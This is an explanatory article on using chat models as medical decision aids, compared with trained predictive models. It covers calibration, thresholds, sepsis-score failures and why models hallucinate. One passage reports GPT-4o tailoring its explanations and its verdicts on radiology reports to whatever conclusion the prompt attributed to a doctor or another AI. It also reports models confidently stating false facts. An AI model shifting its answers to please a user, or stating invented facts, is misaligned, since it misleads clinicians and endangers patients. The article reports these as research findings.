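# Chat-Style Language Models as Decision Aids: How They Differ from Predictive Models and Where They Fail

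## What it means to use a chat model as a decision aid

A decision aid is a system that informs a choice a person still makes. Computerised decision aids have mostly used predictive models, which learn from past cases with known outcomes to estimate one specified outcome, such as death within 30 days. Since the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, people have also used chat models to help them make decisions. These are large language models trained to answer in conversation, and they respond to almost any question in fluent prose. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

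Suppose a 71-year-old man comes to an emergency department with pneumonia, and the doctor must either admit him or send him home with antibiotics. She could use a common mortality score such as CURB-65, which gives a point each for confusion, raised blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. Say the hospital has its own computerised version, which its statisticians fitted to several thousand earlier patients, and it gives her only a number, a 12% risk of death within 30 days. The form has no field for recording that he lives alone or that he stopped taking his blood thinner last week.

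She could instead type the whole story into a chat model and ask what to do. The model would return several paragraphs with a probable diagnosis, other possibilities (a clot in the lung, given the blood thinner), advice to admit him and the name of an antibiotic. The reply can draw on anything she mentions. But the score's designers checked their percentages against which patients lived and died, and she has no such record for this reply.

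Her use of either system is high-stakes, because a mistake could kill the patient and she may get no chance to correct it. A court filing or a decision to use military force is high-stakes in the same sense. Developers make a similar distinction. For example, Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a usage policy with separate requirements for high-risk uses.

### How developers make and run a chat model

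In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer collects an enormous body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of this text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. It does this by reducing a penalty, usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is 1.61 at *p* = 0.2 and 0.69 at *p* = 0.5. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue a clinical note or a legal brief convincingly. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true, which is one reason chat models produce fluent falsehoods.

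Anthropic says it trained Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, on public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. The model's knowledge stops in May 2026, so it lacks a drug warning from June unless somebody supplies it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the data, labour and computing for a leading system now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A hospital can fit its own mortality score, but if it wants a leading chat model, it has to choose from those that a few companies have built for general use.

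A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training makes it answer them more reliably. In one part of post-training, workers pick the better of two answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. Another part uses graded tasks, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. The decision whether to admit a man with pneumonia is much harder to grade than a sum. For each graded task, the model generates many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones.

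According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, model improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from model size alone. The extra computing lets a model generate intermediate steps before its final answer. The gains have been largest on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

When the doctor sends her question, the model computes probabilities for the first token of the reply. Software selects one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete. After the words "the most likely diagnosis is", the token "pneumonia" might get a probability of 0.7, which describes how likely the text is to continue with that token, not how likely the patient is to have pneumonia. The selection depends on a setting called temperature.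 At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, while at higher values it selects partly at random, so the same question can produce different replies.

Many products add retrieval, in which software fetches documents and places them in front of the question before the model replies. Developers also connect models to tools. The model outputs a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text. One such tool could be a predictive model, so the doctor could use both options together. The chat model could pass the patient's findings to the mortality score and base its reply on the 12%.

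### Terms for measuring a decision aid

In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether each of 100 real radiology reports from Stanford Hospital showed a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Fifty of them did. When the researchers simply asked for a prediction, the model flagged 44 of those 50, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases flagged, was 88%. It left 49 of the other 50 reports unflagged, so its specificity, the share of non-cases correctly left unflagged, was 98%.

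A doctor cannot judge from these two figures alone how far to trust a flag, because that also depends on how common the condition is. The researchers excluded reports that mention embolism by name, and only about 5% of the harder reports that remained were positive. If the same rates held for 1,000 of those remaining reports, the model would flag 44 of the 50 patients with a clot and 19 of the 950 without one, so about 70% of its flags would be right.

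The decision threshold is the probability above which the user acts. The doctor would admit the man whose risk is 12% if her threshold were 10%, but not if it were 15%. The threshold should depend on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose she counts sending home a patient who then dies as nine times as bad as admitting one who would have recovered at home, and suppose for simplicity that admission would prevent the death. Admission is then the better choice when 9*p* exceeds 1 − *p*, that is, when the risk *p* is above 10%. With a mortality score, she does this weighing herself. A reply such as "I would admit him" combines an estimate of the risk with a judgement about how bad each mistake would be, and she cannot tell from it what either one was.

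A risk score is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives each of 200 patients a 12% risk of death, about 24 of them should die. If 50 die, the score understates the risk, and the doctor will send home patients she would have admitted had she known their true risk. Calibration alone is not enough, because a score that gave every patient the hospital's average risk would be well calibrated but would not help her choose whom to admit.

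Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know". Suppose a model gets 77 of 100 questions right when it answers all of them. If it abstains on 20 hard ones, of which it would have got 5 right, it gives 72 correct answers out of 80. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 77% to 90%, and the user avoids 15 wrong answers but loses 5 right ones. That trade is probably worthwhile for drug doses but may not be for trivia.

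### What people ask a chat model to do

These measures suit questions that can be answered with yes, no or a percentage, but much of what people want from a chat model is not an answer of this kind. Chappidi and colleagues reviewed 113 papers from 2023 to 2025 in which a language model supported a human decision, and sorted the uses into 17 recurring roles, which they call "archetypes". Medicine was the largest field, with 29 papers. The archetypes overlap a good deal, and most of those relevant here can be grouped into five requests that the emergency doctor could make.

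She could ask for a fact, such as the right dose for a patient with weak kidneys. The review calls this role "knowledge checker" and separates models that rely on what they absorbed in training from those that draw on an outside collection, such as scientific articles on environmental control in broiler chicken farming. She could also ask for options, such as other conditions that might explain the symptoms. In a stricter version, called "counterargument", she commits to a diagnosis first, and the model then argues for the next most likely one.

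Or she could ask for a recommendation. Here the model may turn patient data into a prediction, much as a mortality score does. It may also give a second opinion after a doctor has formed a view, or apply a professional society's published guidelines to the case. She could also give the model her own plan and ask for criticism. Some of the reviewed systems provide criticism by playing devil's advocate against a group's majority. Finally, she could ask for a summary of the patient's file, or for an explanation of the findings that the patient will understand.

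She can check a recommendation against her own judgement. A faulty summary is harder to catch, because she can only notice a missing line by reading the file that the summary was meant to save her from reading.

Of the 113 papers, 48 combined at least two of these roles, most often a prediction and the model's own explanation of it. Explanations from a model deserve some suspicion. Chappidi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain another system's verdict on a radiology report, once with the verdict given as positive and once as negative. GPT-4o cited a small filling defect in an artery as a sign of embolism when the verdict was positive, but described the same defect as possibly too slight for a definite diagnosis when the verdict was negative. A doctor who saw only one of these explanations would have had little reason to doubt it.

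The role also changed the model's verdicts. Across seven versions of the prompt, accuracy on the same 100 reports ranged from 87% to 95%. It was lowest when the prompt stated that another AI system had read the report as negative and asked GPT-4o to judge that reading. The model still caught 44 of the 50 embolisms, as it had with the simple request, but its false alarms rose from 1 to 7. At that rate, false alarms among the 1,000 reports above would rise from 19 to 133, and only a quarter of the flags would be right.

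Including a doctor's opinion in the prompt also changed GPT-4o's answers. It flagged 40 of the 50 embolisms when the prompt said a doctor's reading was negative, and 45 when the prompt said it was positive. For six reports, GPT-4o gave whichever verdict the prompt attributed to the doctor. The test covered one older model with one wording for each version of the prompt, and a spread of eight reports in a hundred is not large, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer systems. Still, an accuracy figure for GPT-4o on embolism is hard to interpret without knowing the question it was asked.

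### How many people seek such advice

About half of American adults use chatbots, with 49% doing so in February 2026 and 51% in June (Pew Research Center, 2026). In the June survey of 3,488 adults, 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons (Pew Research Center, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter wanted to find out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% wanted help deciding whether to go to a doctor. Health use was more common among adults under 30 (44%) than among those 65 and over (17%).

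KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. In the June survey by Pew Research Center, 47% of those who used chatbots for health rated the information extremely or very helpful, and only 5% found it unhelpful. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because patients often never learn whether the advice was right.

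Estimates of how many physicians use AI depend heavily on what counts as use. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026, gives a headline figure of 81%. That includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers, so 72% is the better figure for actual use, and a good part of that use is paperwork. Among uses closer to decisions, 39% of physicians used AI for summaries of research and standards of care, three times the share in 2024, and 17% used it for help with diagnosis. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that by November, more than half of the physicians surveyed by Doximity, an online professional network for US physicians, said they used AI every day.

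Usage logs are more precise than surveys. A study in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026 followed about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners on OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical information. They sent about 270 million queries between January 2024 and June 2026, or roughly 285 each. Monthly users grew from 355 to 703,265 over that period, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Clinical decisions, notably about treatment and management, accounted for 51.9% of queries, and diagnosis made up 13.9%.

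Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) points out that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. The study measured use but did not check whether the answers were right. Many of the questions were about a field other than the clinician's own, where a clinician is least likely to notice a wrong answer. The share of such questions ranged from 35% in the lowest specialty to 88% in emergency medicine.

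## A predictive model and a chat model given the same patients

A mortality score and a chat model learn from penalties of the same form. In training, a typical score incurs a penalty of −ln *p* for each patient who died and −ln(1 − *p*) for each who lived, where *p* is the risk it predicted. In pretraining, a chat model incurs a penalty of −ln *p* for each token, where *p* is the probability it gave that token. Training therefore fits the score to patient outcomes and the chat model to text that people wrote.

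Suppose a fraction *q* of the patients with a certain set of findings die, and the score gives all of them a risk of *p*. Its average penalty for these patients is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so with enough patients, training pushes the stated risk towards the death rate. A chat model's pretraining instead pushes the probability of each token towards how often it follows the preceding text in the training data. When the model writes "the risk of death is 12%", its training may never have included a penalty based on how many patients with those findings died.

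A predictive model requires the same variables, in the same units, for every patient, whereas a chat model accepts a written case description, a table of blood results or a question about either. The chat model generates any number in its reply token by token, like the rest of the text.

A predictive model always answers the same question, so a hospital can test it on past patients and get a fair idea of how well it will work on similar ones. A test of a chat model covers one question in one wording, and GPT-4o's accuracy on the Stanford embolism reports moved by eight points when the prompt changed.

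Versions of a predictive model are easier to track than versions of a chat model, but it can still get complicated. Epic Systems, a US company that sells hospital record software, released a model for predicting sepsis (organ failure brought on by infection) in 2018 and a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from Epic showing that 95 health care organisations used the second version in August 2025 and more than 100 still used the first. Hospitals can refit the second version to their own patients, so two hospitals with "the Epic model" may be running different models. Someone using a chat model on a website may not be able to find out which version replied. Some companies offer dated copies through a programming interface, and careful researchers use these to keep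 the version constant.

### Choosing when to act

The doctor in the pneumonia example had a threshold of 10% because she counted one mistake as nine times as bad as the other. The same reasoning works for any pair of costs. Let C_FN be the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse it is to leave a true case alone than to act on it. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm, meaning how much worse it is to act on a non-case than to leave it alone. For a patient with risk *p*, leaving the patient alone has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Acting is the better choice when

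*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP, which rearranges to *p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad, it is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

The thresholds researchers use for real conditions vary a good deal. In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Bigan and Dufour (2026) judged predictions of death from sepsis over thresholds from 5% to 30%. By the formula, a doctor who uses a 5% threshold counts a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and one who uses 30% counts it as a little over twice as bad. They used 2% to 15% for a form of acute leukaemia that needs urgent treatment, and 30% to 60% for the spread of stomach cancer to the lymph nodes. A doctor who uses a 60% threshold counts a false alarm as worse than a miss.

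The rule compares a patient's risk with a fixed number, so the risk must be accurate, and ranking patients correctly is not enough. In terms of odds, the rule is to act when *p*/(1 − *p*) exceeds C_FP/C_FN. Suppose a score ranks patients perfectly but reports triple everyone's true odds of dying. A doctor who trusts it makes the same decisions as one who has the true odds but considers a miss three times as bad as the first doctor does. With her threshold of 10%, the emergency doctor would admit anyone whose true risk was above 3.6%, as though she thought a missed death was 27 times as bad as a needless admission. She could not detect the error from the score alone.

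### ChatGPT and XGBoost on brain haemorrhage

*Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) compared a predictive model and a chat model on 435 intensive-care patients with bleeding in the brain that was not caused by an injury, 86 of whom died in hospital. Both models received the same 18 variables from each patient's admission, including the pupils' reaction to light, the three parts of the Glasgow Coma Scale (a measure of consciousness), the strength of each limb and the use of drugs to keep up blood pressure.

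The predictive model was XGBoost, a standard method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. It had been trained on 1,016 other patients from the same three hospitals. ChatGPT had no such training. The researchers asked it for each patient's probability of death, using four prompts. The "zero-shot" prompt contained no example patients, and the "few-shot" prompt added some from the training data. The other two prompts, one with the examples and one without, also included an instruction to reason step by step.

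The table converts the published rates into numbers of patients, so the false-alarm counts are approximate. Each system's "balanced" threshold maximises the sum of its sensitivity and specificity.

| System and prompt | AUC | Deaths flagged at 0.5 (of 86) | False alarms at 0.5 (of 349) | Balanced threshold | Deaths flagged there | False alarms there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.913 | 50 | 17 | 0.16 | 71 | 60 |
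| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 0.874 | 83 | 154 | 0.86 | 65 | 84 |
| ChatGPT, few-shot | 0.861 | 85 | 216 | 0.86 | 65 | 85 |
| ChatGPT, few-shot with reasoning | 0.864 | 77 | 115 | 0.74 | 64 | 85 |
| ChatGPT, reasoning only | 0.868 | 77 | 123 | 0.88 | 65 | 88 |

The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 86 patients who died and the 349 survivors can be paired in about 30,000 ways. XGBoost ranked about 2,600 of these pairs in the wrong order, and ChatGPT between 3,800 and 4,200, depending on the prompt. ChatGPT's ranking was clearly worse, but still respectable for a model not trained on these patients.

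The larger difference is in the probabilities. At a threshold of 50%, XGBoost missed 36 of the 86 deaths and raised few false alarms. ChatGPT missed three deaths with the zero-shot prompt. With the few-shot prompt it missed one, but it flagged 301 of the 435 patients. To balance missed deaths against false alarms, a hospital would have to set the threshold at 16% for XGBoost and at 74% to 88% for ChatGPT. It could find those thresholds only by collecting outcomes for its own patients, and with enough outcomes it could train a predictive model instead.

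The death counts largely establish that ChatGPT was miscalibrated. Kuo and colleagues ran no formal test of calibration and warn against reading their results as direct evidence of miscalibration, which is more cautious than necessary. With the zero-shot prompt, ChatGPT gave about 149 patients a risk of death of 86% or more. If those estimates were right, at least 128 of these patients should have died, but 65 did. XGBoost gave 67 patients a risk of at least 50%, and 50 of them died, as expected from a reasonably calibrated score. The prompt may partly explain ChatGPT's results, since it asked for a "relative" likelihood of death, and ChatGPT may have given that instead of an absolute probability.

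The harm done by the inflated numbers depends on what the flag is for. If it brings a senior doctor to the bedside, and the hospital thinks a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the right threshold is 0.5. At that threshold, XGBoost would make 53 mistakes and zero-shot ChatGPT 157, while a hospital that flagged nobody would make 86. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, zero-shot ChatGPT at 0.5 does harm equivalent to 181 false alarms, compared with 341 for XGBoost at 0.5 and 195 for XGBoost at 0.16. So ChatGPT's numbers happened to suit a hospital that considers misses much worse than false alarms. The hospital could not have known this in advance, and under the rule it would have acted at 10%, a threshold for which the study reports no figures.

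ChatGPT also weighed the 18 variables differently. When the researchers asked it to rank them by importance, its rankings correlated only modestly with XGBoost's (between 0.32 and 0.47, where 1 is full agreement). It consistently put the motor part of the coma scale near the top, while in XGBoost that variable was among the least important. A doctor would probably find ChatGPT's ranking sensible, but the motor score may add little once a model has the other signs of consciousness, and a system can learn that only from patient data.

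The comparison favours XGBoost in some ways. The researchers split one group of patients at random, so XGBoost was tested on patients from the same hospitals and years as those it was trained on. A fixed table of 18 variables also suits a predictive model far better than a chat model, which can also read a written account of a case. The examples in the few-shot prompt were all patients who died, which may well explain why that prompt produced the most false alarms. For each prompt, the researchers submitted all 435 patients to ChatGPT in a single batch, which is not how a doctor would use it. They used the ChatGPT website in March 2026, when it offered GPT-5.3 Instant, and could not record the exact version.

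### How far the gap extends

Other comparisons suggest that the size of the gap depends on the outcome being predicted. *TRIAGE* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on two sets of hospital records, alongside GRU-D, a neural network trained on such records. For death in hospital, GPT-5.1 had an AUC of 0.839 and GRU-D had 0.871. For the onset of sepsis within six hours, the AUCs were 0.722 and 0.897. Sepsis was rare in those records, and averaged over all levels of sensitivity, about 9% of GPT-5.1's sepsis flags were correct, compared with 57% of GRU-D's.

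Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, found a similar split with a small open model that returns a probability instead of text. Without training on the outcome, it ranked patients by risk of death about as well as XGBoost (AUC 0.926 against 0.902, a difference that could be due to chance). XGBoost, trained on up to 1,000 local patients, was clearly better at predicting whether an emergency patient would be admitted (AUC 0.809 against 0.745). This makes sense because medical writing contains a great deal about which patients die but very little about how readily a particular hospital admits people.

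Its stated risks of death, however, were much too high, averaging 31% when 2.6% of patients died. A doctor using a 10% threshold would have found the average patient far above it. Lee and colleagues corrected the risks with a simple adjustment. They multiplied each patient's log-odds by one number and added another, fitting both numbers to local outcomes. This kept the patients in the same order of risk. Fitting the numbers on 50 patients reduced the average gap between stated and observed risk from 29 percentage points to about 3.

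The test slightly favoured MedJev, because the researchers had adapted it on clinical notes from the same hospital database that supplied the test patients. But Qwen3.5-9B, the general-purpose model behind it, still had an AUC of 0.899 for death. Its stated risks were off by 43 points on average, even more than MedJev's. Together with the brain haemorrhage study, this suggests that a language model can rank patients by risk of death fairly well without being trained on outcomes. The probabilities it states are less reliable, and anyone who wants to compare them with a threshold needs local outcomes to correct them.

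### Small datasets and free-text notes

A predictive model needs past cases, and for a rare disease a hospital may have only a few dozen. Bigan and Dufour tested how GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, perform with so little data. They chose three patient datasets that appeared after the models' training data ended, so neither model could have memorised the answers. In each test, the language models received data on 10, 20 or 50 patients with known outcomes in the prompt, then classified 400 others. The conventional methods trained on the same 10, 20 or 50 patients.

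With 10 patients, both language models beat every conventional method on all three datasets, with AUCs from 0.78 to 0.94. The conventional methods needed about 50 patients to do as well. The researchers then removed the medical meaning from the prompts. Creatinine became "C1", the values became standardised numbers, and "dies" became "1". The advantage disappeared, so it had come from the models' prior medical knowledge. The raw probabilities were again very poor, almost all close to 0 or 1, and had to be recalibrated before anyone could use them with a threshold. Bigan works for TinyPred, a company that may have a commercial interest in predictions from small datasets.

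The language model's advantage is not certain even at this size. *An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models for Augmenting Small Health Data* reports a comparison in which the predictive methods also had data on artificial patients created by a generative model. With 50 real patients and this added data, two predictive methods ranked patients better than a language-model classifier. A hospital with 10 cases of a rare disease would probably do better with a language model, but with 50 cases either approach could do better.

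Some evidence from large datasets also favors language models. *Bio-Inspired Artificial Intelligence Multimorbidity Score for Human–Machine Clinical Risk Stratification* describes a score for people with several illnesses, computed with the help of a language model. On UK Biobank, a large British health study, the score's C-index (a version of the AUC for the time until an event) was 0.810, compared with 0.778 for an XGBoost model given the same raw variables. The results were nearly the same across five repeated runs and with other language models.

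One would expect chat models to do best on free text, because a table of variables leaves out most of what doctors and nurses write down. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) turned the notes from 702 intensive-care admissions into prediction questions. They split each patient's record at a random moment. A model read the earlier notes and wrote questions about what might happen next, such as whether the patient would need dialysis or a blood transfusion. It then answered them from the later notes. This gave 6,900 questions with known answers. The researchers kept 500 for testing and trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on the rest.

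Before this training, the open model's forecasts were barely better than a constant guess. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 0 or 1), was 0.199. Answering 24.8% to every question, the share of training questions whose answer was yes, would have scored 0.200. After training, the model scored 0.145, and the average gap between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies fell from 13 percentage points to 4. GPT-5, given only a prompt, scored 0.146 and was also about 4 points off, so a strong general model can give usable probabilities for some questions without training on outcomes.

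One trained model answered all these questions, whereas a hospital using conventional methods might need separate models for dialysis, transfusion and so on. But Turtel and colleagues did not test any conventional model on the same patients, so their study cannot show how much the notes add. All three researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs and trained the model with its software.

### Language models trained on outcomes

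Language models that haven't been trained on patient records predict poorly more because of their training data than because of how they work. Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026) showed this with Mistral-7B, a small open model, in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*. When they asked it which hospital patients would die, its AUC was 0.627, not far above guessing. XGBoost reached 0.868 on the same records. They then trained Mistral-7B in two stages, first to continue patients' records written out in words, and then to predict the outcome. Its AUC rose to 0.932, the highest of any method in the study.

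When the researchers replaced descriptions such as drug names with bare codes and repeated the training, the same model's AUC fell to 0.871, about level with XGBoost. The model's knowledge of medical language helped, but only after the researchers had also trained it on outcomes. Mistral-7B is far smaller than the leading chat models, so its AUC of 0.627 doesn't indicate how they would do without training.

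*TRIAGE* reports a similar result for a model of only four billion parameters. Simple training on outcomes raised its AUC for death from 0.697 to 0.864. When a model argues for a verdict and then gives a probability, the verdict pushes the probability towards 0 or 1. To avoid this, the researchers trained the model to write the case for survival and the case for death without a verdict, and took the risk from the probability of the final token. With this method, the AUC was 0.873, level with the specialised networks, and the predicted risks were on average within about 4 points of the observed rates. Doctors also got a written argument for each side.

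Training on outcomes does not guarantee good probabilities, however. In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three older medical language models on hospital notes in the usual way and found them overconfident. For death within seven days, an extra training stage that penalised confident mistakes cut one model's Brier score from 0.032 to 0.015. The usual training here gave extra weight to the few patients who died, which helps a model identify them but also tends to inflate its risk estimates.

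A language model trained on past patients to predict one outcome is a predictive model, and a hospital can test it like any other. These results therefore don't support asking ChatGPT for a prediction, but they do suggest that a hospital building a new score should consider starting from a language model, if it can afford the computing.

### How predictive models fail

The Epic sepsis model shows most of the ways a predictive model can go wrong. Its first version ran in hundreds of US hospitals, and several independent tests found that it ranked patients poorly and gave badly calibrated scores. Part of the problem was the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers who tested the model called this definition "imprecise". A model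 trained on such labels learns to predict which patients a hospital billed for sepsis, and they overlap only partly with the patients who had it. Bills also don't record when the illness began.

The first version also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so the score could rise after the doctor had recognized the problem. This looks like a successful prediction in a test on old records, but it doesn't help the doctor treating the patient.

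Epic made changes in the second version to address these criticisms. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had first refitted the model to its own patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at all four. But the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many cases that its own threshold caught. At these thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis.

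Even these figures may overstate the model's accuracy. The model computes a new score every 15 minutes, and most studies judge it by each patient's highest score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did this for 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston and found an AUC of 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they checked the scores hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Patients without sepsis usually went home within hours, so the model had fewer chances to be wrong about them, which made its results look better under the first method.

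Tuttle and colleagues tested the general version of the model, without local refitting. Wong and colleagues, whose hospitals had refitted it, found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when they judged individual scores over the next 12 hours. Refitting probably explains some of the difference, though the two teams' methods also differed. Epic recommends refitting. Vaidya reports that the company responded to a critical review of its prediction tools by saying that most of the studies had tested first-generation models and that the current sepsis model allows for local fitting.

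A predictive model needs refitting for each hospital because patients differ. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A difference in the death rate alone can make a score inaccurate. Suppose the pneumonia score was trained at a hospital where 10% of patients died and is then used at one where 5% die. Suppose also that the patients who die have the same mix of characteristics at both hospitals, and that the survivors do too. Each patient's odds of death at the second hospital are then a little under half what the score implies. The man with a stated risk of 12% has a true risk of about 6%, so a doctor with an admission threshold of 10% admits him even though his true risk is below it.

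Good calibration is hard to achieve even without such a change. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients so that their true risks were known, as they never are for real patients. With 3,000 patients to learn from and an event that occurred in 10% or 30% of them, three of the four main methods met a basic standard of calibration in 63% to 83% of samples. When the event occurred in only 3%, they met it in 35% to 50% of samples. The fourth method did worse. On real patients, none of the methods stayed well calibrated when the event rate changed, although recalibrating on 500 local patients largely corrected the problem.

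Recalibrating on a small local sample can correct a large error, but it can also make a nearly accurate model worse because the sample is noisy. In Ebrahim's simulations, models trained on 500 patients were already close to the truth, and adjusting them on only 100 local patients made them less accurate. Lee and colleagues got a large improvement from just 50 local patients, but their model's predicted risks of death had been off by 29 points.

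Refitting a mortality score doesn't correct for the care that past patients received, which affected how many of them died. If doctors admitted nearly everyone with a certain set of findings, and most survived because of it, the score will give the next such patient a low risk. But a doctor deciding whether to send him home needs to know his risk without admission, and the data include hardly any similar patients who were sent home.

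A predictive model also estimates only one outcome, from a fixed list of variables. In the brain haemorrhage study, that list includes neither the patient's age nor the size of the bleed. A doctor who knows that the patient is 88 and the bleed is large cannot enter either fact. XGBoost will return the same number for a man of 50 with a small bleed if the listed variables match, so she has to adjust it herself. A sepsis score, likewise, does not show where the infection is or which antibiotic to give. She could ask a chat model those questions, and Kuo and colleagues suggest using the two together, with the trained model supplying the risk and the chat model helping to interpret it.

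## Why chat models state falsehoods fluently

A chat model that helps a doctor interpret a risk can also give her plausible statements that are false or unsupported, which researchers call hallucinations. The term covers several kinds of mistake. In the pneumonia case, the model might get a fact wrong, such as the maximum dose of an antibiotic. It might contradict the doctor's message by stating that the man still takes his blood thinner when she has just typed that he stopped. Or it might make a reasoning error, such as listing his findings correctly but adding up his CURB-65 points wrongly. She can catch the contradiction by rereading her message and the wrong total by redoing the sum, but she has to look up the dose to find that it is wrong.

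*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the common labels "intrinsic" for hallucinations that contradict the prompt and "extrinsic" for those that contradict the training data or the outside world. Contradictions can be hard to separate from faulty reasoning. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Those answers contradict the prompt, which contains the word, but the mistake is in the counting. It probably happens because models process such a word as a few tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spells the word out first and counts correctly. According to *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, no widely accepted test covers all these kinds of mistake.

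The theory of why chat models state false facts is better developed than the theories of their other failures. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

### How pretraining leads to false facts

Models repeat some false statements from their training data, but Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would lead to errors even if every training text were true. Their proof links generating valid text to the simpler task of judging whether a given text is valid.

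A finite set of plausible texts can be split into errors, E, and valid texts, V. A base model, which has only been pretrained, generates each text *x* with probability p̂(*x*). Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the texts in E. The training texts come from a distribution *p* in which errors have zero probability.

Now build a test in which half the items are valid texts drawn from *p* and half are errors drawn from E with equal chances. The model's probabilities supply the answers. A simple rule labels a text valid if p̂(*x*) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and labels it an error otherwise. The share of wrong labels is err_iiv, with "iiv" standing for "is it valid". Kalai and colleagues show that

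err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ is the absolute difference between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the cut-off and the total that the training distribution gives to the same texts.

The factor of 2 arises because valid texts and errors each make up half the test. If the rule labels an error as valid, that error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The rule also labels valid texts as errors if the model gives them a probability at or below the cut-off of 1/|E|. The probability of these texts in the training distribution is twice their share of the test. The model gives all texts at or below the cut-off the same total probability as the training distribution does, to within δ. Valid texts account for at most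 |V|/|E| of the model's total, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and errors account for the rest.

If a person's birthday never appeared in training, the model has no information about which date is right, so it gives the one right date and the 364 wrong ones a probability of 1/365 each. That is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the rule labels every date an error. It therefore mislabels all of the valid half of the test, which makes err_iiv 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost identical to the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

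A base model can avoid errors on such questions only if δ is large. For example, a model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but its δ would be large because it would give that reply far more probability than it has in the training texts. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because whenever a model gives the texts above the cut-off too much or too little probability in total, scaling all their probabilities down or up would reduce its penalty.

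Training data contain some birthdays many times, some once and some never. To estimate how often a model will be asked about a new one, Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing, in which the share of observations that occur exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 200 of every 1,000 birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else, then about 20% of further birthday questions should concern people whose birthday is not in the data at all. A base model answers those questions as confidently as the others, but nearly always with the wrong date, so it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

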